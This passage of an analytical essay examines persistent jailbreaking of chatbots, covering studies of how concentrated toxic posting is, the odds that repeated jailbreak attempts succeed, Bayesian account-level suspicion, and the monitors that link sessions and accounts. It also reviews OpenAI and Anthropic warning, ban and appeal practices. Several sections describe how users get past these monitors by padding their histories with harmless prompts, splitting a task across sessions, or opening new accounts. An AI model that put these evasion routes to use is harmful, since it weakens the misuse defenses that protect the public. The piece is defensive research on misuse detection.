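No account outside the 3.1% could have posted a toxic comment under these rules.

The second step made sense because, when Kumar and colleagues read samples of comments that scored above 0.8, they judged 72% of those from abusive accounts to be toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. But the rule also left out some toxic comments. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, found about 3.8 million more accounts that had posted at least one comment above 0.8 but none above 0.9. If 29% of those comments were toxic, the count missed at least a million toxic comments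 from people outside the 3.1%.

Most of what the abusive accounts wrote was harmless, with toxic comments making up a median of 2.9% of an account's output. These accounts wrote a third of all comments on the site, or about 600 each, compared with 39 for other accounts.

This difference in activity matters because an account needed only one comment above 0.9 to count as abusive. About one comment in a thousand scored that high. If every comment had that chance, an account with 600 comments would have a 45% chance of being labeled abusive, compared with 4% for an account with 39. Heavy use alone could therefore put many accounts in the 3.1%.

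Kumar and colleagues nevertheless found almost no correlation between how much an account posted and how toxic it was (r = 0.01), and concluded that heavy use doesn't explain toxic behavior. They presumably measured toxicity as the share of an account's comments that were toxic. If so, busy accounts were about as toxic per comment as quiet ones, but had more chances to post at least one toxic comment.

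They also sorted 489,000 of the abusive accounts into three groups, using measures such as the share of an account's comments that were toxic and the share of its communities where it had posted a toxic comment.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of toxic comments | Median number of comments | Median toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abusers | 72% | 71% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate abusers | 24% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
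| Serial abusers | 4% | 3% | 25 | 18% |

The accounts with the highest rates of toxic comments contributed very few of them because they rarely posted. Most toxic comments came from regular Reddit users who were occasionally abusive. The chatbot equivalent would be a heavy user who occasionally attempts a jailbreak.

The groups are based on rates, not counts, so they don't show how much the accounts with the most toxic comments contributed. But the study also found that about 16,000 accounts, roughly 0.05% of the total, posted at least 100 toxic comments each, which adds up to at least 11% of all toxic comments. The median abusive account posted six toxic comments.

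### Toxic tweets from many users

A study of Twitter seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 58.5 million tweets from conversations involving either five news outlets or candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. They found that 41% of users in the news conversations and 44% in the election conversations posted at least one toxic tweet.

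Saveski and colleagues grouped users by how many toxic tweets they had posted, using a logarithmic scale on which each group covered a range several times as wide as the one before. The groups of users with a moderate number of toxic tweets contributed the most, each posting 15–18% of the total. The researchers concluded that toxicity was spread across many mildly to moderately toxic users instead of coming from a few highly toxic ones.

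The result is evidence against a handful of extreme accounts posting nearly all the toxic tweets, but a small share of users could still post a large share of them. Suppose 512 users post one toxic tweet each, 256 post two, 128 post four, and so on up to eight users who post 64 each. Each of the seven groups posts 14% of the toxic tweets, so none stands out. Yet the 24 users with the most toxic tweets post 29% of them. If 58% of all users posted none, about the average for the two Twitter datasets, those 24 are 1% of users.

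A chart of logarithmic groups shows how toxic the typical author of a toxic tweet is, but not how few users produce half of all toxic tweets. That would require a Lorenz curve or the share posted by the top 1% of users.

### How the threshold changes the picture

Part of the gap between 3.1% of accounts on Reddit and more than 40% of users on Twitter probably comes from where the researchers looked. The Reddit data covers most of the site's English-language comments, while the Twitter data covers conversations about news and politics, where people often argue.

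The definitions of toxicity also differ greatly. Saveski and colleagues used Perspective's general toxicity score and counted any tweet above 0.531 as toxic, a threshold they chose by comparing the scores with human judgments. The Reddit study required a severe toxicity score above 0.9. When Lee and colleagues lowered that threshold, the share of Reddit accounts that counted as toxic rose more than tenfold. Kumar and colleagues tested a stricter rule that required several severe comments instead of one.

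| Rule for counting a Reddit account as toxic | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| At least five comments above 0.9 | 0.3% |
| At least one above 0.9 | about 3% |
| At least one above 0.8 | 13.9% |
| At least one above 0.7 | 20.6% |
| At least one above 0.5 | 33.1% |

The same 18 months of comments can therefore support a claim about a tiny minority or about a third of all accounts, depending on the threshold. The 33% is probably much too high, because Kumar and colleagues sampled comments scoring above 0.5 from non-abusive accounts and judged only 19% of them to be toxic. But a strict threshold misses people whose abuse is milder or worded in ways the classifier doesn't recognize.

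A longer study period, like a lower threshold, tends to make the group larger, because each person has more chances to do something once. More people will almost always have tried something at least once in their lives than in the past month, even if nobody's behavior changes.

The rule also affects how concentrated the behavior looks. A low threshold includes many people with one or two minor incidents, so the most active offenders account for a smaller share of the total. A rule that requires five incidents excludes those people and leaves a small group that is persistent by definition.

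Readers can also overestimate the number of offenders by judging it from the amount of harmful content. Lee and colleagues asked Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, and the average answer across three surveys was 41%, which is too high even under the loosest rule in the table. The participants were much better at recognizing which comments the classifier would label toxic, so misunderstanding the definition doesn't explain the error. They seem to have assumed that a lot of toxic content must come from many people.

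Jailbreaking figures also depend on how jailbreaking is defined. The survey's 25% includes anyone who ever pushed back after a refusal, while the seven copied prompts counted in WildChat came from at most 0.6% of addresses. The two figures also cover different populations and periods, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the definition.

Online activity is often somewhat concentrated among a few users, but the degree varies widely. Two addresses may have produced 88% of the sessions on one set of decoys, while toxic tweets came from more than 40% of users. Jailbreaking could fall anywhere in that range. Unlike people who post on Reddit or Twitter, chatbot users write in private and get an immediate reply. If the reply is a refusal, they can try to get around it within seconds. That could make a few people extremely persistent or encourage many people to try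 once or twice.

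## Judging an account by its history

A jailbreak that fails 98% of the time is still useful to someone who can try again within seconds. A prompt-level defense ignores earlier attempts, so it can refuse nearly every time and still fail against a patient user. An account-level defense can stop the attempts early, but only if it can distinguish that user from someone who chats a lot or writes thrillers.

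### Fifty tries at 2%

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier tries. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of getting past the defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after ten tries and 64% after 50. Few people try that many times, since users in Kireyev's samples sent another message after only about 14% of refusals.

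Now suppose the company also closes an account after the fifth detected try. If a detector flags each try with probability 80%, whether or not the try succeeds, the user gets 6.25 tries on average (5 ÷ 0.8), and the user's chance of success falls to about 12%.

To get from one detection to the next without a success, the user must fail on every undetected try in between and on the next detected one. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.98 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.98), or 97.5%. The probability of reaching the fifth detection without a success is 0.975^5, or 88%.

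Even if the detector caught only 20% of attempts, the chance of success would fall from 64% to about 38%.

New accounts undo much of this. A user who works through five accounts has a 47% chance of success. With eight, the chance is back to 64%, because the user again gets about 50 tries.

### When the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one try to the next, which holds well when an attacker repeats a single request with random variations. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests and found that the success rate for each request followed the predicted curve.

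The chance of success over repeated tries can't be calculated from an average over many requests. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 20% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average is 2% per try, but after 50 tries only 10% of the requests have succeeded, not the 64% that a 2% chance on every request would give. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a small share of requests that almost never succeed can slow the rise in the average success rate, so that it approaches 100% along a power law instead of exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, although its model also has the chance of success vary between prompts.

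People can also learn from a refusal and reword the request, which raises p over successive attempts. The 64% could be too low for a skilled user and far too high for someone requesting something the model never provides.

An account's apparent success rate also depends on how success is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to work 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when another model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Each extra try adds another chance that a useless answer will be counted as a success.

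The account limit also assumes that detections are independent. An 80% detection rate could mean that the detector catches every attempt by 80% of people and misses every attempt by the other 20% because of how they word them. The first group would have a 10% chance of success before their accounts closed, and the second group would keep the full 64% chance. The average would be about 20% instead of 12%, and the people still using the service would be those whose attempts the detector misses.

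### How suspicion builds up

A rule that closes an account after five flags ignores everything else the user has sent. Bayes' rule takes the unflagged prompts into account too:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a persistent user ÷ chance of it from anyone else)

On a hypothetical service, one user in 1,000 is persistent, so the odds that a new user is persistent are 1 to 999. A classifier flags 40% of a persistent user's prompts and 0.5% of everyone else's. Each flagged prompt multiplies the odds by 80 (40 ÷ 0.5), and each unflagged prompt multiplies them by about 0.6 (60 ÷ 99.5).

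| Prompt | Result | Odds | Probability that the user is persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| First | Flagged | 80 to 999 | 7% |
| Second | Not flagged | 48 to 999 | 5% |
| Third | Flagged | 3,859 to 999 | 79% |

A user with one flagged prompt is probably innocent. The classifier rarely flags innocent prompts, but innocent users far outnumber persistent jailbreakers. A user with two flags in three prompts is probably a persistent jailbreaker, but a company that suspended everyone with this record would wrongly suspend one in five of them.

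The result depends heavily on the assumed share of persistent users. If only one user in 10,000 were persistent, the probability after the same three prompts would be 28%. Nobody has published the actual share for a major chatbot, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Closing accounts after a fixed number of flags is a bad rule because it penalizes heavy users. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, an ordinary user who sends 2,000 prompts collects about ten false flags. A five-flag rule would eventually close about 97% of such accounts.

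Under Bayes' rule, ten flagged prompts out of 2,000 are strong evidence that a user is innocent. About nine unflagged prompts offset one flagged prompt, so an account becomes more suspect only if the classifier flags more than roughly one in ten of its prompts.

A persistent user can easily get around that by sending nine or more harmless prompts for every flagged one. A company could look for short bursts of flags instead of averaging over an account's whole history. This would raise more false alarms, since an ordinary user with thousands of prompts will sometimes have a few false flags close together by chance.

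### Novelists and security researchers

The calculation treats false flags as random events that are equally likely for all innocent users. In practice, a novelist writing about a poisoner or a security researcher studying malware may trigger the classifier every day for months. Each person's false flags have a common cause, so the second flag is much weaker evidence of misuse than the first.

Suppose that 1% of innocent users are novelists and researchers doing work of this kind, and that the classifier flags 30% of their prompts. It flags only 0.2% of other innocent users' prompts, so the average for all innocent users is still about 0.5%. The probability that a user with two flags in three prompts is a persistent jailbreaker then falls from 79% to 13%, because most users with that record belong to this 1%.

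A longer history helps only slowly, because the specialists in this example outnumber the persistent users ten to one and flag rates of 30% and 40% are hard to tell apart. A typical persistent user would have to send about 100 prompts before the account was as likely to belong to a persistent user as to a specialist. A company that used the 0.5% average would be almost certain of its wrong conclusion long before then.

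A related limit applies to groups of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies people who copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the copiers appears in half of all weeks, a detector that raises false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can catch at most 2% of copying campaigns.

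Khilar gives the example of a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts. In tests, innocent groups of three or ten accounts working through a set of math problems triggered the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as copying did.

More flags of the same kind can't tell the two groups apart. The company needs evidence that differs between them, such as what the flagged prompts ask for, or whether a security researcher can show who employs them. A reviewer could find some of this evidence by reading the conversations, but that would reduce users' privacy.

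*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way to detect risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, recommends classifying the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages and warns against using the results to judge particular users. That limit is sensible for a tool meant to improve the chatbot, but the purpose of an account-level defense is to judge particular users.

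### Using earlier messages in a conversation

Instead of counting flags, a detector can read what the user wrote earlier. The simplest version stays within one conversation.

The more messages a conversation has, the more likely a prompt-level filter is to raise a false alarm, just as repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 40% chance of at least one flag.

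*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector on recorded conversations, first with each message alone and then with the user's earlier messages included. Including the earlier messages reduced false alarms from 51% of harmless conversations to 22%, and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. A 22% false alarm rate is still far too high to justify closing accounts. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 82 harmless conversations.

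*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) borrows from the systems banks use to spot stolen cards. Its detector monitors AI agents, which can read files, send email and run programs. In a typical attack, one turn gets the agent to read a sensitive file and a later turn gets it to email the contents to an outsider, though either step could be innocent by itself.

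The detector computes 42 features after each turn. These include the share of the last three actions that were risky and the number of turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something out. A set of small decision trees converts the features into a risk score in under five milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught). A perfect detector scores 1.

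| Method | What it sees | F1 | Attack sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model classifier | Current turn | 0.26 | 15% |
| Keyword filter | Current turn | 0.40 | 68% |
| Language-model classifier | Last three turns | 0.71 | 77% |
| Fraud-style detector | Whole session so far | 0.76 | 92% |

Most of the improvement in F1 came from using three turns instead of one. The fraud-style features added little to F1 but raised the share of attacks stopped from 77% to 92%.

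The F1 score of 0.26 also understates how informative single turns are. The classifier that saw only the current turn scored attacks higher than harmless sessions in 85% of comparisons. Its F1 was low because its threshold was set so high that it caught only 15% of the attacks, with no false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught more.

Yu and colleagues generated all 12,000 sessions from templates, without using real accounts, and half of the test sessions were attacks. The attacks last two to four turns, so the study supports judging a session by its history but provides little evidence about judging an account over weeks.

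### Linking separate sessions

A user can split a task across conversations so that no single one looks harmful. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tried to catch this with detectors that judge a user's whole history. They first gave the detector a user's most recent prompts, up to about 100. An attacker could defeat this by sending enough harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out of view.

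They then kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from the whole history and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for histories. With a smaller model they had trained on similar attacks, the chance rose only from 76% to 79%. Padding the history with harmless prompts still raised the false-alarm rate considerably.

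This design may also be unfair to heavy users. The judge receives the 30 worst prompts but not the number of harmless ones, so ten false flags could again make someone with 2,000 prompts look guilty. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested histories of 10 to 400 prompts, assembled from generated questions rather than real accounts.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, August 2026) describes a detector that tracks what users have obtained and ignores what they ask for. Experts first list the parts that an attack requires. For phishing, these might include a fake login page, a misleading email and instructions for putting the page online. A language model then reads the chatbot's replies in each session and marks which parts they contain. The detector adds these to a running list for each user and raises an alarm once the user has enough of the parts for any one attack.

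Requesting the same part twice adds nothing, and harmless sessions don't erase anything. This helps against users who try to bury their requests. When Isak and Dressman copied one attack session's messages 25 times into a history, a detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%. Magnet caught 66%, down from 73%.

One study compared three detectors on 336 user histories. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages, which are consistent with an even split between attack histories and harmless ones.

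| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 61.0% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 84.0% |

Linking sessions made a large difference. Magnet caught five more attacks than the other detector that linked sessions and raised one fewer false alarm, but that lead could easily be due to chance.

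The attacks came from AI models playing the attacker in two scenarios, phishing and making a firebomb. Isak and Dressman mixed these attacks with real WildChat conversations but didn't include histories of real attackers. They also assumed that each attacker keeps one user ID.

Magnet's list only grows, so it could work against heavy users, just as a fixed count of flags could. Over a year, a web developer who builds login pages and writes password-reset emails might collect most of the parts needed for phishing. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attackers' histories and found little change in performance, but this doesn't show what happens to harmless users with very long histories.

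Persistent jailbreakers might also escape notice for a while. A list of what a user has obtained would still be empty after 50 refusals, and would stay empty until a jailbreak worked. To step in earlier, a company would need a record of what the user asked for too.

### What the test scores leave out

Half of the cases in these tests are attacks, but attacks are rare on a real service. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker and Magnet kept the error rates from its test, only about 2% of the users it flagged would be attackers. It could still be useful for choosing accounts for a person to review, but not for closing accounts automatically.

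*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the F1 score because it changes with the share of attacks in the data. The paper instead reports how many attacks a detector catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless cases. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic conversations, each judged separately, so it can't show whether a user's history helps detect attacks.

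Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful conversations in which the model refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the language models tested, detectors that were supposed to judge only the model's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. These are false alarms for a system that decides whether to interrupt an agent, because the agent did nothing wrong, but a refused request for help with a crime is still useful evidence about the user when judging an account. A company should therefore store the request and the outcome separately instead of using a single flag for both.

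### Histories spread over several accounts

A user who switches accounts starts each one with a clean record. In Khilar's tests, 50 simulated copiers sent no more prompts per account than ordinary WildChat users, and checks on individual accounts caught essentially none of the campaigns. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with similar prompts caught 86–100% of the simplest campaigns, depending on the type. But the copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

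Jailbreakers may be easier to link because they reuse text that works. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor with 1,159 user IDs, but they kept reusing versions of the same jailbreaks. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation soon stopped improving detection.

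In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false alarm rate (about 1.5%). The gap was wider when there was less harmless traffic, and a large chatbot would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Similar prompts don't prove that one person is behind several accounts, since strangers copy the same jailbreaks. A match may be enough to block the prompt but not to close all the accounts.

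*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a company can't link a person's accounts, it needs another way to connect them or a cost for opening new ones.

### Volume is not severity

The case for acting on accounts is that restricting a few of them, such as those of WildChat's heaviest fiction users, could remove a lot of flagged traffic. Reviewers would then have fewer flags to read and more time for each one.

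A company can sharply reduce flagged jailbreak attempts without preventing much harm. Suppose ten people make 900 attempts in total to get erotica, and 100 other people make one attempt each. Two of the 100 want help with a weapon. If each weapon request carries 1,000 times the expected harm of any other attempt, suspending the ten heaviest users removes 90% of the attempts but only 30% of the expected harm.

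Some dangerous users never appear in counts of jailbreak attempts. In January 2025, someone set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, leaving one person dead and seven injured. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recount that the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A chatbot could answer questions like the last two without a jailbreak. A system that linked the attacker's questions might have detected a pattern, but it would also detect one in a crime writer's questions.

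If a dangerous request succeeds 2% of the time, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. When the prompt-level defense is strong, the people who get past it are disproportionately those who kept trying. Limiting retries is therefore worthwhile even if most persistent users are only a nuisance, provided the company looks for the few who want something dangerous rather than the users with the most flags.

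### What each level can cover

Combining the two levels works much better than using either alone. The table uses the earlier example, in which the detector flags 80% of attempts, and adds a better filter that lets through 0.2% of them.

| Chance of success per try | 50 tries, no account limit | Account closed after the fifth detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 12% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 1% |

Making the filter ten times as strict helps about as much as closing the account, and doing both cuts the chance of success over repeated tries to about 1%. Closing the account doesn't change the chance that a single try succeeds, which is 2% with the original filter and 0.2% with the stricter one. Prompt-level defenses therefore have to provide most of the protection when one answer could do serious damage, and they also suit copied jailbreaks.

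Account history is most useful against people who keep rewording a request or collect the pieces of a task in separate conversations. A company could also use it to take milder measures than suspension, such as applying a stricter filter to an account with several recent flags or asking a person to review the account.

How much evidence a company should require depends on the harm it wants to prevent and the action it plans to take. In the Bayes example, accounts with one flag include about 12 innocent users for every persistent one. Reviewing all of them makes sense if catching the persistent user prevents more than 12 times the harm done by a mistaken review. That could easily be true for a request about a nerve agent, but hardly for one about erotica. Closing an account harms an innocent user much more than reviewing it does, so closure should require more evidence.

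Even a very low threshold can't help with the first prompt on a new account. It is therefore useless against a user who opens a new account for each attempt, unless the company can link the accounts.

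## How companies warn, suspend and ban accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, prohibit jailbreaking and act against accounts that repeatedly break their rules. Their public rules list the actions they may take but not how many jailbreak attempts would trigger each one, so outsiders can't estimate how long a persistent user would keep access to either service.

### From a flag to a ban

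OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged activity and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behavior over time.

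The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. If it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

Human review helps protect thriller writers and other innocent users whose conversations the systems flag.

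OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. It doesn't explain how its systems combine these signals. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under a rule from October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. The effect of this rule depends on what "several" means. Three in one day would be a sign of persistence, but a limit of ten with no time window could eventually catch a crime writer who uses ChatGPT every day.

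For less serious violations, OpenAI can start with a warning. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the choice between a warning, limited access and termination depends partly on the severity of the violation and the user's past violations. OpenAI says on a help page that it may deactivate an account if the user ignores warnings. Users can appeal OpenAI's decision.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy doesn't set an order for these steps, but Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations as one reason for a ban. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, warnings depend on the level of violations across their whole account.

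Anthropic also states that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself mean a user has violated the policy. This should protect people whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake, as long as Anthropic considers the content of those requests in its monitoring.

### Repeated requests for child sexual abuse material

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a series of responses to ChatGPT users who seek child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will interrupt the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user toward help. OpenAI will remove the conversation and pause access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, except for specialist support. After further violations, OpenAI may restrict access for longer and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

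The company's earlier policy was stricter. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes immediate bans for anyone who tried to generate or upload such material, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organization that collects such reports. The new steps may not replace that rule entirely, because Newsroom America describes them as a response to attempts to find material. Uploading it may still lead to an immediate ban.

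A pause makes retrying much slower. If OpenAI detected every attempt and never imposed more than a 24-hour pause, 50 attempts from one account would take about seven weeks. The longer restrictions should stop most people well before that. But users also learn from a pause that the company has noticed them, and some may then open another account. It is too early to know how often that happens.

### Abuse of a model is not a jailbreak attempt

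Anthropic updated its Usage Policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12. One new rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing are exempt.

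Abusing a model is different from trying to jailbreak it. Someone who insults Claude for an hour may not want anything it is trained to refuse, and a jailbreak prompt can be polite. The two overlap when a user threatens the model to get a forbidden answer. Because the threats are meant to get that answer, they fit better under Anthropic's separate rule against jailbreaking. A study that counted every abusive conversation as a jailbreak attempt would include people who were only angry.

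The main response to abuse is for Claude to end the conversation. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new rule doesn't mention bans. Anthropic could still ban users, because its power to suspend or terminate access applies to the whole policy.

Claude has been able to end conversations since August 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* describes this as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The feature covers persistent requests for child sexual abuse material or information that would enable large-scale violence, so it can affect persistent jailbreakers as well as abusive users.

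Ending a conversation is a limited defense against jailbreaks. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* notes that the user can immediately start another one from the same account. Ending the conversation stops jailbreaks that build on earlier messages, but Kireyev's data suggest that many people already retry refused requests in new conversations. OpenAI's rule on violent fixation goes further because several ended chats can lead to a pause. Goa found no published figures on how often Claude ends conversations.

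### What the ban counts can't show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The table also includes the company's figures for late 2024, early 2025 and late 2025. The last column is calculated.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
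| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The increase could reflect more misuse, stricter enforcement, more users or a mix of these.

Jailbreaking may account for only a small share of the bans. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service. Many violations of its Usage Policy involve no jailbreak either. The policy prohibits sexually explicit content, for example, so a plain request for erotica can break it.

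Ban counts also can't show how concentrated violations are, because they don't include the number of violations per account. Suppose two services each report banning 1,000 accounts, and the banned accounts on each service had 10,000 violations in total. On the first service, every account had ten violations, so the top 1% of banned accounts accounted for 1% of the total. On the second, ten accounts had 901 violations each and the other 990 had one each, so the top 1% accounted for about 90%.

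Strict enforcement can hide persistent users. If a company bans every account after its first violation, each banned account will have exactly one violation, even if the same person opened hundreds of those accounts. To identify persistent users, the company would have to link each person's accounts and count the violations together.

Appeals are a poor measure of how many bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the number it imposed. But only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and some innocent people presumably gave up or opened a new account. Anthropic granted 11% of appeals, and if the same share of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic may also have rejected some valid appeals. Some appeals also concern bans from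 an earlier period.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for bans or appeals. It lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Neither figure is a count of people, because there is about one piece of content per report, and someone who uploaded 50 files at different times could account for 50 reports.

The figures OpenAI publishes under EU law have a similar problem. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, such as removing the content and closing the account. The company also records warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count includes people who were warned but never lost access.

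### A banned user with a second account

OpenAI has confirmed that a user it banned had another account. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect in June 2025 without contacting the police.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They closed the account but saw no sign of credible and imminent planning, which was the company's threshold for a referral at the time.

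OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed the attacker's second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The case isn't evidence about jailbreaking, because O'Leary doesn't mention any attempt to get around a refusal. She also doesn't say when the attacker opened or used the second account, or what the conversations were about, so we can't tell whether the account contained warning signs or whether ChatGPT helped with the attack.

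A ban applies to an account, and the person behind it may keep using the service through a new one. As the earlier calculation showed, new accounts undo much of the benefit of closing old ones. If the company fails to link the two accounts, the first account's history doesn't count against the second, even though reviewers judged the first serious enough to close.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would only have kept the attacker off ChatGPT. The attacker could still have used another chatbot or committed violence without one. A police referral might have done more. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account to police if it discovered it today.

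The value of a lower threshold also depends on how many people with similar accounts never hurt anyone. One attack isn't enough to estimate that number, even if it makes the change easy to favor in hindsight. Nor is one case enough to estimate how often banned users return. Many may return unnoticed, and this case came to light only because the user became notorious.

O'Leary also promised better detection of people who evade bans, prioritizing the most dangerous. That seems sensible, given limited resources, since someone who returns to write erotica is much less worrying than someone who returns after describing a planned attack.

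### Mistaken bans and slow appeals

A mistaken ban can cut someone off from their work and saved conversations. A user of OpenAI's developer forum described such a ban in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*. The user had built a bot to moderate Discord chats and suspected that its instructions about which content to delete had triggered the ban. The report is unconfirmed, but the explanation is plausible because a moderator's instructions may name the same material that a classifier looks for.

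More accurate classifiers reduce such mistakes. Newsroom America reports that in OpenAI's evaluation, the company's newest image classifier flagged 48% fewer images than its predecessor while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image was therefore nearly twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9). Human review is still necessary. At invideo AI, which tested the classifier, only one in four flagged cases led to a ban, so an automatic ban in every flagged case would have meant about four times as many bans.

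The ordinary work of security researchers and biologists can look dangerous. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting them apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program, which offer adjusted safeguards to people who qualify. The applications give the company evidence about a user's purpose, but it has no similar program for novelists.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but only after the user has lost access. Anthropic currently warns of longer response times for appeals and requires people to log in with the banned account to reach the form. Banned users can export their data, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. When OpenAI removes a flagged conversation, the user may find it harder to explain what they were doing.

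Starting with a 24-hour pause limits the harm to innocent users, as long as repeated temporary restrictions don't lead to a ban without a review.

### Shared accounts and connections

An account's history can mix the behavior of several people. OpenAI lists inappropriate account sharing as a reason for deactivation. This discourages sharing but doesn't help reviewers work out who sent a flagged message. If two siblings share an account and one gets it banned by repeatedly trying to jailbreak ChatGPT, the other loses access too.

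The problem is larger for companies and websites that offer a chatbot to their own users. Anthropic's warnings to developers reflect violations across the whole account, so a few persistent users could lead to a warning for a large service. OpenAI presumably saw all of WildChat's visitors as a single customer, so a ban prompted by the 200 or so heaviest fiction users would have cut off everyone else.

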